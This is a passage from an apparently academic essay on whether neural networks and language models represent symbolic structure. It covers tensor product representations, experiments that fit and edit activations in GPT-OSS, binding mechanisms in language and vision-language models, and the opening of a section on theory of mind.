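The verb is the same in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the example leaves it out. Adding the vectors for the two animals gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) for both sentences. The sum records which animals the sentence mentions, but not which one does the chasing.

The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The results form a matrix, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. For cats ⊗ subject, the first row is (1 × 1, 1 × 0) and the second is (0 × 1, 0 × 0). To represent the whole sentence, one adds the matrices for its filler-role pairs:

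| Sentence | Subject's matrix, by rows | Object's matrix, by rows | Sum, by rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |

The two sentences now have different representations, and multiplying each sum by the subject vector (1, 0) recovers the sentence's subject. For the first sum, the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. The second sum gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

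The role vectors do not have to be this simple. If the object vector were (1, 1), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, 0) would give (1, 1), a mixture of both animals. Multiplying it by (1, −1) would give (1, 0), or cats, because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a vector for picking out one role always exists if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

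This scheme avoids the problem with "John-agent". The vector for cats is the same whether cats chase or are chased, and one operation combines any filler with any role. A system that can represent "cats chase dogs" in this way has everything it needs to represent "dogs chase cats".

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the summed matrix merges the contributions of its parts, whereas a written sentence physically contains the word "cats", and a process can respond to it. A theorist can calculate what the parts of the matrix were, but in their view it does not follow that those parts affect what the network does. They also argued that someone could just as easily build a network without this structure, so connectionism does not explain why minds have to be systematic. Tensor products were then a proposal for designing networks, and it was an open question whether networks would learn and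 use such representations on their own.

### How well networks generalise

Other researchers tested networks on combinations they had not seen. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks that had learned "jump" only by itself, but other verbs in many combinations, almost always failed on commands such as "jump twice". In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found a similar weakness in networks that translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. As McCoy and colleagues recount, a network that had met "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word appeared as an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn said people never have this kind of gap.

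In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a network using meta-learning. Normally a network learns one fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, but in meta-learning it works through many small problems, each with its own examples and test questions. In one problem, the examples might show that "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "lug" means a blue circle, and the network must then interpret "lug fep". The words mean something else in the next problem, so memorising them does not help, and the network has to learn how to work out a new system from a few examples.

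A standard transformer trained in this way became much better at handling new combinations. According to Griffiths and colleagues, it also captured the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models did, because people use shortcuts that depart from the rules. The experiment shows that a network does not need built-in symbols to acquire this skill. However, the researchers designed a symbolic system to produce the network's practice problems. To explain how people acquire the skill, we would also need to know where they get comparable practice.

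Language models go well beyond these tasks. Even the early model GPT-2 wrote novel sentence structures, with about 67 per cent of its sentences having a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. In 2025 Griffiths and colleagues still saw a gap between models and people. For example, capital letters or misspellings could lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. But people share some of the models' apparent failures. Both judge the validity of an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

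General-purpose language models have since disproved long-standing mathematical conjectures. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* discusses two of them: the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, and the unit distance conjecture, open for about 80. The claim that language models only repeat combinations they have seen is no longer plausible. But we can't tell from their answers whether they combine ideas using symbols, so McCoy and colleagues examined their activations.

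### Replacing activations with an equation

McCoy and colleagues began with a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One part of it, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector, and another part, the decoder, writes out the reversed list from that vector. The vector must therefore contain the letters and their order. The researchers wanted to know whether it contained them in the form of a tensor product representation, and wrote their hypothesis as:

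activation = W(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + b

Here *f*ᵢ is the vector for a filler, *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role, and the sum runs over all the pairs in the input. The weights W linearly transform the summed matrix into a vector with the same number of entries as the network's own, and b is a fixed vector added for every input.

To use this equation, the researchers had to specify the roles. The role of Z in Q M Z C could be "third from the left", "second from the right", both together, "between M and C", or just "present", which ignores order. For each proposal, they adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation matched the encoder's vectors as closely as possible. Then, for each new list, they gave the original decoder a vector computed from the equation in place of the encoder's and checked whether the decoder still wrote the correct answer.

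When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, it did so at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten copies of the network. It did poorly when the roles were counted only from the left or ignored order. With positions counted from both ends, average accuracy was also at least 97.3 per cent for each combination of four network designs and three tasks.

The results suggest that an equation doesn't fit well just because it has many adjustable numbers. Roles based on neighbouring letters, similar to the scheme in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model, did worse than positions counted from both ends, even though there were 729 neighbour-based roles and only 21 position-based ones. The equation that ignored order did fit well when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order makes no difference.

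McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They looked at the activation for the full stop after a list or sentence, where a model first has access to the whole text. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from that activation alone, then gave it vectors from the equation instead. With subject, verb and object as the roles, the network correctly reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet". For more complicated sentences, using word positions as roles worked much better than using grammatical roles. The activation therefore seems to encode mainly word order, which is a kind of structure, but not the syntax trees that linguists draw.

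### Six tasks in one language model

The experiment on full stops showed what a newly trained network could extract, and left open whether the language models use the same structure themselves. McCoy and colleagues tested this in GPT-OSS-20b, a model that OpenAI makes available for download. They gave it six tasks:

- working out sums such as "7 + -6 * 3"
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
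- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past-tense sentences to the present tense
- turning statements into yes-or-no questions

The model scored 76 per cent on the logic problems, 94 per cent on the passives and more than 96 per cent on each of the other tasks.

The researchers replaced the activations for the problem with vectors from the equation, at every layer and for every token except wording that was the same in all the problems. They left the activations for the instructions unchanged. GPT-OSS then had to answer from the replacement vectors.

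The best results came from roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x". The activation for each word also had to include each earlier word, in a role that depended on the positions of both words. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" could then contribute differently to the activation for "poet", which it describes, than to the one for "spy". With these roles, the replacement lowered the model's average accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points, with the largest drop in arithmetic.

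The equation preserves the model's answers better than it reproduces the activations. When Zhang and McCoy fitted it to activations for full stops in three language models, it accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in each, which could leave much unexplained. Activations probably contain much that doesn't affect the answers on these tasks. The results support the claim that the models have symbolic structure that matters for such tasks, but not that their activations contain only that structure.

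### Editing one part of a thought

If a sentence's activation is a sum of vectors, a researcher should be able to change one part without changing the rest. From the activation for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added its vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the subject. GPT-OSS should then answer as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The change comes entirely from the fitted equation, unlike in activation patching.

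The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit, and on average the model gave the predicted answer 90.3 per cent of the time. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in "-2 + 3 * -4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Moving a relative clause from the object to the subject worked 95.8 per cent of the time, even though the model also had to change a verb from singular to plural to match its new subject.

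Editing the activation of only one word usually worked almost as well for replacing that word with another, but much less well for moving it to a new role. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in one place and spreads information about structure across several tokens. In a further test with sentences, edits usually succeeded when they followed the grammatical structure and usually failed when they followed only word order.

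In these experiments, changing one part of a tensor product changes the network's answer in the way the theory predicts. This is good evidence against the objection that the parts have no effect on what a network does. Fodor and Pylyshyn needed parts to explain how thoughts are related and how mental processes can respond to their structure. If merged parts can explain both, it is unclear why a theory of psychology should also require the parts to be physically separate, as words on a page are.

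### Combinations that the equation had not seen

The equation might have succeeded only because it had learned one vector for "scientist-as-subject" and an unrelated one for "scientist-as-object", which would be Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John-agent" again. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation again without certain filler-role pairs. In the letter experiments, for example, they left out every list with C in third place. They then tested the equation on lists that contained the missing pairs.

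They compared the results with a deliberately strong baseline. For example, if the list is A M C D Q W and the missing pairs are A in first place, C in third and D in fourth, an equation that treats every pair as a separate unit could still place M, Q and W correctly. The other three letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so it would be right one time in six. In general, the baseline for *n* missing pairs is 1/*n*!. With only one missing pair the baseline is 1, because the letter has only one place left to go, so the informative cases are those with several missing pairs.

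In those cases the equation did clearly better than the baseline for nearly all the small networks, for the full stops in all seven language models, and for every task in GPT-OSS except arithmetic, one of the six. This result matters most to the old debate because it suggests that the networks combine a filler with a role in roughly the same way each time. If each pair had its own unrelated vector, the equation would have had no basis for predicting the missing ones.

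### The roles come from the researchers

McCoy and colleagues had to choose the fillers and roles in advance. For GPT-OSS, they defined a procedure for each task that labelled every word with its role. If they had chosen badly, the equation would have failed, as it did with several of the roles they tried. But success does not show that the network uses exactly the roles they chose. Positions counted from both ends include all the information in positions counted from the left, so an equation that used both counts would also fit a network that used only the left one. Many other schemes for storing structure in vectors are special cases of the same equation, and these experiments cannot distinguish between them.

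Another concern is that the equation might give GPT-OSS cleaner information about structure than the model normally has, because the labels already contain the result of analysing the sentence. Fitting the equation to the model's activations rather than to the correct answers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The editing experiments are more convincing on this point because they start from the model's own activations and change only part of them.

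The equation also doesn't describe how the network produces its representations. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network multiplies fillers by roles, and they compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. A symbol system also needs processes that operate on its symbols, and researchers have found candidates for these among attention heads, including some they call symbol abstraction heads.

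### Why generalisation can still fail

If networks combine fillers and roles so regularly, their failures on cases as simple as the hedgehog are puzzling. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop regular representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors form a pattern in which king − man + woman is close to queen. But word2vec is only a lookup table. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, training would not have moved its vector into the right place, even though the other words' vectors would still form a regular pattern.

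A network trained on sentences might have the same limitation. Training may give "hedgehog" as a subject a vector that fits the pattern without teaching the network to produce the right vector for "hedgehog" as an object. The tests with missing pairs do not rule this out, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs when they fitted the equation but not when they trained the networks. The results therefore show that the combinations a network was trained on form a regular pattern, but not that the network would extend the pattern to a new combination. This explanation is still a hypothesis for networks more complex than word2vec.

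Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why someone who learns a new word as a subject can immediately understand it as an object. A network that can handle words only in roles where it has already seen them does not explain this human ability. Large language models are hard to test for it, since they have probably seen almost every common word in almost every role. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on invented words or by training them on data with certain combinations removed.

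### Dispensable, implemented or approximated

Two of the possible conclusions also appeared in the past-tense debate. Eliminativists think that networks make symbols unnecessary, while implementationalists think that a successful network must be running a symbol system. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) defended a position between them, which he called limitivist. He held that symbolic theories give an approximate, though often very good, description of what a network does, and that only an account in terms of units and activations is exact.

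He compared the two kinds of theory to Newtonian and quantum mechanics. If quantum mechanics is right, the perfectly rigid bodies of Newton's theory do not exist. Physicists still need Newton's theory to explain how large objects move, and quantum mechanics shows why it works so well at that scale. In the same way, a theory of networks could show why symbolic explanations succeed without implying that the mind follows their rules exactly.

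*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues for a view close to eliminativism. It holds that learning to manipulate symbols takes people effort, and that they mostly do it with outside help such as written equations. Experience and intuition guide the search for a proof, and even professional mathematicians publish mistakes, which would be surprising if thought were built on reliable symbolic rules. AI for mathematics has also moved away from formal symbols. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language Lean reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold.

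This is persuasive about mathematical research, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking how the mind represents a thought as simple as "John loves the girl", which takes no conscious effort. A mathematician can make mistakes in a proof and still have structured representations of each sentence in it. The results from GPT-OSS count against the stronger claim that networks don't use symbols internally. The model learned to represent roles and fillers without anyone building them in, and its answers depended on those representations.

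McCoy and colleagues also reject implementationalism and side with Smolensky, citing two results. The first is that their edits worked only 90.3 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because the failures could come from mistakes in their equation. In the second, more interesting result, the separate network had to reconstruct complicated sentences from the activation for the full stop in GPT-OSS's middle layer. It was right 71 per cent of the time with those activations and 96 per cent of the time with vectors from the equation, even though it had trained only on the model's own activations. They conclude that the activations contain an imperfect version of a symbolic structure, and that the equation provides a cleaner one.

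An implementationalist can reply that every physical system is a little noisy. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already said that a classical theorist can attribute random variation in behaviour to the physical medium that runs the symbolic process. A commentary printed with Smolensky's article also expressed doubt that any formal account of the brain, including a connectionist one, would be exact. If the departures from perfect symbols are only noise, it matters little whether a network approximates a symbol system or implements one badly.

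The limitivist position becomes a distinct theory if the departures are useful, as they might be for the many parts of language that follow rules only loosely. In the GPT-OSS experiments, replacing the activations with perfectly regular ones reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. But these experiments could hardly have shown that the departures are useful, because a short conventional program could do all six tasks perfectly, so irregularity had nothing to contribute. A better test would be to make the same replacement while the model interprets idioms or judges how natural a sentence sounds. If its performance dropped sharply however well the researchers chose the roles, that would show that the model was using the irregular part of the activations.

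Griffiths and colleagues use Marr's levels to try to settle the dispute. At the computational level, they think symbolic systems describe the problems that people and networks must solve, such as speaking a language with a grammar. At the algorithmic level, neural networks may give a better account of how people solve them. Psychologists used to infer symbols at this level from people's ability to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly. Networks can now do these things too, so Griffiths and colleagues argue that these abilities are no longer evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level.

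That argument is sound only if the networks do these things without symbols at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledged that a better understanding of networks might show that they implement symbolic systems. McCoy, an author of both papers, has since helped provide evidence that networks at least approximate such systems. The success of language models is therefore a poor reason to remove symbols from theories of human thought. It is also a poor reason to keep them, because what a model learned to do may not be what people do.

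### What follows for people

The results support the conclusion that a system can acquire symbolic structure by learning. The networks started with random weights and no built-in fillers or roles. This counts against the claim that such structure must be innate in every system that has it, but not against the claim that it is innate in people. Language models learn from text written by people who may themselves think in symbols, and a child, who hears far less language, might need some innate structure. The variety of the data may matter as well as the amount.

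McCoy and colleagues make no strong claim about the brain. They found the same kind of structure in networks of very different designs, which is some reason to look for it in brains too. They also note that language models' activations can predict brain recordings, and that their equation can predict the activations, so the equation might predict the recordings. This is little more than a reason to try it, because high brain scores may depend mostly on the meanings of individual words, while the equation's success on these tasks depends on structure. The two kinds of study also used different sentences. James Fodor and colleagues' experiment gives a more direct hint, since the model that sorted words by role fitted the brain patterns best, though only weakly.

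The test with missing pairs could also be run on people. Researchers would record brain activity while volunteers read sentences in which "scientist" appears only as an object and other nouns appear in both roles. They would then fit the equation to these recordings and use it to predict brain activity for sentences in which "scientist" is the subject. The predictions should be better than chance if the brain combines fillers and roles as the equation does, but not if it stores "scientist-as-subject" as a separate unit.

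## Binding: how models keep track of what belongs to what

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. France and Thailand play the same role, so to work out where Bob lives, a reader has to keep track of which country goes with which person. This is called the binding problem, and psychologists first studied it in vision.

### Binding in human vision

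The brain analyses an object's colour and shape in separate streams. In 1980 Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed feature integration theory to explain how these features are combined. On this theory, features stay unbound until a person attends to a location, which binds the features there. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* describes the main evidence, which came largely from search tasks. People quickly find a blue square among red squares because it is the only blue object. They are much slower to find it among red squares and blue triangles, because other objects share its colour or its shape and they have to check the objects one at a time.

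If attention binds features, people should bind them wrongly when they cannot attend properly. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported such errors in 1982 and called them illusory conjunctions. For example, someone whose attention is overloaded may report a red X after being shown a red O and a green X. The parietal cortex helps direct visual attention, and *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search* reports that people with damage to it on both sides of the brain often make errors of this kind.

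Feature integration theory explains when binding happens, but not how neurons record the result. The brain could have separate neurons for each combination, such as "red O", but with ten colours, ten shapes and ten locations, it would need 1,000 kinds of neuron instead of 30. Christoph von der Malsburg and others proposed that neurons use timing. The neurons for "red" and "O" would fire together, and those for "green" and "X" would fire together at other moments. This idea, binding by synchrony, gained support in the 1980s from recordings in the visual cortex of kittens. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* reports that neurons responding to a continuous contour fired within milliseconds of each other, even when up to 7 millimetres apart. The theory remains disputed. In 2023 the neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema argued that neurons can mark what belongs together by firing faster.

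### Matching tags

A language model has no neurons that fire in step, but it can still answer questions about Alice and Bob. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it does so with abstract tags, which they call binding IDs:

1. The model adds a tag to the activation for "Alice" and a matching tag to the activation for "France".
2. It gives "Bob" and "Thailand" a different pair of matching tags. The tags do not depend on the words, so any other name in Bob's place would get the same one.
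3. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.
4. It finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of this account on LLaMA-30b. The first, factorizability, is that the only information in a country's activation that affects the answer is the country and its tag. Suppose another text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. "Italy" should then have the same tag as "France", because both belong to the first pair. When the researchers replaced the activation for "France" in the original run with such an activation, the model matched Alice with Italy, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. When they also replaced Alice's activation with Carol's, the model matched Carol with Italy. When asked about Alice, it gave all the candidate answers roughly equal probability.

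The other prediction is position independence, meaning that the model does not link Alice to France because the two words are close together. Transformers encode where each token stands in the text, and Feng and Steinhardt changed this information so that the two names gradually moved past each other. If the model relied on location, its answers should have switched completely, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later, regardless of whom it belonged to.

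They also edited the tags directly. They averaged over many texts to estimate the difference between the first tag and the second, then used this difference to swap the tags of the two countries. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect. When they swapped both, the tags matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

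Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from the two families they examined, and IDs taken from one task worked in others. However, they found a question-answering task that a model solved in another way, so binding IDs are not its only method.

### Tags that record order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what the tags contain. They gave Llama2-7B descriptions of what was in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and then asked what one box contained. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, they found a direction in the middle layers that corresponded to the order in which the boxes were mentioned. Activations for the first box lay at one end, followed by those for the second, the third and so on, whatever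 the boxes were called.

Moving an activation along this direction changed the model's answer about what Box Z contained. One step changed it to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". In one example, a third step should have produced "coat", the fourth object, but the model answered "map" again. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within a range or skip one.

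This is consistent with position independence. The model uses the order of the pairs to assign tags as it reads. After that, it matches the tags, so moving the words makes little difference.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested whether models count names or facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In three models, activations for questions about people like Carol were closer to the typical activation for a second fact than for a third in at least 96 per cent of cases, so the models were counting facts. Zhou also computed the average change in activation between questions about the first fact and questions about the second, and added it to the activations for questions about new lists. In lists of four facts, this vector and similar ones for other pairs of positions made a Qwen model select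 the intended fact 84 per cent of the time, a Gemma model 54 per cent and a Llama model 36 per cent. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

### Longer lists need other methods

Order works well for two or three pairs, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that it becomes unreliable in longer lists. They designed pairs of texts to separate three ways in which a model could find an answer. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation for the last token of the second text into the run on the original. The new answer reveals what that activation contained:

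| What the copied activation contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The place in the list (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the three methods positional, lexical and reflexive. With the reflexive method, the model appears to need the answer in order to find it, but the method helps because a transformer's attention only reaches backwards. After reading "Tim loves tea", a model cannot go back and store "tea" in the activation for "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it can't look for a name that has "tea" stored with it, so it needs a pointer to "Tim" that it set up earlier.

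The result in the third row of the table would be the same whether the activation contained a pointer or the answer "pie" itself. To distinguish between these, the researchers changed "pie" in the second text to "cod", a word that was not in the original text. The model did not answer "cod", so the activation contained a pointer, which now had nothing to point to. When they copied the activation from one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

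They tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights. In lists of 20 pairs, place in the list largely determined the answer for pairs at the beginning and end. For pairs in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the models' behaviour, and the signal was so blurred that it often pointed to a neighbouring pair. There the models relied more on the other two methods. A formula combining all three methods matched one model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only place in the list scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every answer the same probability.

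A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the right pairing. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models lists of eight pairs followed by random tokens. Where a model made enough errors to analyse, they trained a probe to read the right answer from its activations. On questions the model got wrong, the probe was right about 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight. In a related test, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised the accuracy of all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. Some of these errors therefore occur because the model fails to use a pairing it has stored, much as a person may know a name but fail to recall it.

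### Variables that can stand for any word

Binding also matters for abstract rules. "Cup sky cup" follows the pattern ABA because its first and third words are the same, while "cup sky sky" follows ABB. Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants, and psychologists have cited such learning as evidence that people process symbols. The rule applies to any words, so a learner can't master it by remembering which words tend to occur together.

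Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a rule and an incomplete third, such as "cup sky cup, tree nail tree, frog lamp". The right continuation is "frog", and the model completed 95 per cent of such sequences correctly. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that do most of the work:

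- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the words within each example. Because the third word of "cup sky cup" matches the first, they mark it as an A.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, look at how the earlier examples ended and predict that an A comes next.
- *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word that A stands for in the incomplete example, which is "frog".

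To test whether the early heads represent A and B rather than particular words, the researchers compared "cup sky cup" with "sky cup cup". Both end in "cup", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied activations at this final word from one run into the other, the model shifted towards the answer required by the source run's rule. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two words in the incomplete example. They then switched off heads of each kind, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

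Yang and colleagues say their results point towards a resolution of the debate between symbolic and neural network theories. Networks can reason abstractly without built-in symbols, as connectionists claimed, but they do it by learning to process symbols, an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn thought any such system would need. The experiments support this description for one model on one task, but they don't show that every network that learns such rules must work this way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found small networks that learned the first kind of head but applied the rule without the other two.

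It also depends on what counts as a symbol. The heads use a variable that can stand for any word, and they can look up its current value, which is a central part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant. But an ABA pattern has no phrases inside phrases, so the task cannot show whether the model builds complex structures from its variables. Yang and colleagues also found that the variables keep some information about the particular words. They suggest that this could explain why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about it. People show similar effects, and the researchers suggest that they may also process symbols approximately. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it on people.

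### Confusing features in crowded pictures

Binding is harder for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave Treisman's search task to GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four could tell without a mistake whether there was a green circle among red ones, even with 50 other objects in the picture. When they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

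The models' counting also resembled people's ability to judge the number of objects at a glance. People can do this reliably, without counting one by one, for up to somewhere between four and six objects. The models were accurate up to about five and much worse from six onwards. They did better when all the objects had different colours and shapes, which suggests that the number of objects was not the only difficulty.

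In another experiment, Campbell and colleagues asked the models to describe pictures containing different numbers of "feature triplets". A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because someone who mixes up their features could report a yellow X. The models made more errors on pictures with more triplets. These models are now old, but *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes current vision models as much worse than the brain at binding when objects are crowded or share features.

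Campbell and colleagues compare the models to people who must respond before they can attend to each object in turn. They trace the limits of both to the use of the same features for many objects. A system that represents "red" the same way everywhere can apply what it learns about red triangles to red squares, but it risks confusing the two when both are present. A separate code for every combination would avoid this confusion but generalise poorly. They therefore infer from the models' binding errors that the models combine reusable features.

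That inference is weak if it rests on errors alone, because a model could also make mistakes in crowded pictures for other reasons, such as blurred details. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from the internal activations of one model, Qwen2.5-VL. The activations for two objects that shared a colour or a shape were partly similar, as one would expect if the model reuses features. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern predicted for reusable features and at 0.63 with the one predicted for separate codes. During search, the model's attention also went mainly to the wrong objects that shared a feature with the target.

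In their search and counting tasks, however, Campbell and colleagues told the models to describe each object before answering. People who go through a picture one object at a time count accurately, so the comparison with hurried people holds only if describing objects one by one doesn't make a model attend to them one by one.

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to give the coordinates, shape and colour of each object before answering, and another to answer directly. The training pictures for counting had at most ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15, the accuracy of the copy that answered directly fell to 0 per cent on the larger counts, while the copy that gave coordinates first still did well. In Molmo, another model that had learned to point to objects, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. When the researchers replaced its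 attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a second, it became more likely to write the second object's coordinates.

These results support Treisman's claim that serial attention can prevent binding errors. They also suggest why such errors occur, since nobody designed the models to confuse features. They are weaker evidence about the details of human search, because psychologists usually measure how long people take, while Campbell and colleagues measured how often models were right. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) also points out that people see less detail at the edge of vision and have to move their eyes to compensate, so they may search slowly for reasons unrelated to binding.

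### What the models imply about theories of human binding

Language models show that a system can bind without synchrony, so timing is not the only possible solution. Tensor product representations had already shown this in theory, and it does not refute the claim that brains use timing. Binding may also be easier for a transformer than for a brain, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token. If it had to add all its vectors together, the sum for "Alice, France, Bob, Thailand" would contain each word once and each tag twice, whichever country belonged to whom, and the pairings would be lost. Adding tags to words works only because the words are stored separately. If the same neurons have to represent several objects at once, the brain needs more than added tags. It could use synchrony, multiply features together as in tensor products, or attend to one object at a time,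 and only evidence from brains can show which.

The kind of tag also seems to depend on the input. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models tag objects by their location in the picture, and traced binding errors to failures of these tags. Location is central in human vision too. According to *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*, people usually bind features only when the features are close together in space. Order of mention may therefore be a natural tag for a system that receives only a sequence of words, while people who read a text might use something else, such as a mental picture of the scene.

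Models' memory resembles people's in some ways. Zhou found that models retrieve the first fact in a list most easily, and people also find it easiest to retrieve the person mentioned first. When people misremember an object, they often report a feature of another object they saw, which psychologists call a swap error. Models make similar errors. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that fewer than 1 per cent of the memory errors of 54 models were values that had not appeared in the text. But almost any method of retrieval that sometimes picks the wrong item could produce swap errors, so these similarities are poor evidence that people use an order tag.

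An experiment could test this more directly. Volunteers would read twelve facts one at a time, such as "Carol eats the pear", and then answer questions like "What does Carol eat?" Some lists would contain a similar name, such as Carla, far from Carol. If people find facts by their place in the list, their wrong answers should mostly come from neighbouring facts, whereas if they search for the name, most should be Carla's food, wherever she appears. The models combine both methods and rely more on names in the middle of long lists. If people do the same, a similar name should add more errors for facts in the middle of the list than for those at the ends.

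People read neighbouring facts close together in time, so confusing them would not show that people tag facts by number. The researchers could put a half-minute pause between the sixth and seventh facts in some lists. If people tag facts by number, they should confuse these two about as often with the pause as without it, but if they go by when they read each fact, they should confuse them less often after the pause. In that case, the models' order tags would be a poor guide to how people remember.

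## Theory of mind: whether belief tracking can be learned from text

In the 1985 Sally-Anne test, a child watches a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. To give it, the child has to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. This is partly a binding problem, but the child also has to understand that Sally will act on a false belief.

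Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, recall the results of a similar test from 1983. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. When asked where Maxi would look, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57 per cent of four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of six- to nine-year-olds did. Psychologists disagree about what changes during these years.

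### Accounts of the human ability

Some psychologists think that people are born with a mental module specialised for reasoning about beliefs. On this view, three-year-olds fail false-belief tests because the tests also require them to follow a tricky question and set aside what they themselves know. Supporters argue that even children under two can pass a false-belief test if it doesn't depend on complex language. Critics reply that only tests in words can show that a child understands false beliefs. This account applies to language models only if it is extended to claim that every learner needs such a module. In that case, a system trained only on text should fail, or should pass only by tricks that stop working when the story changes.

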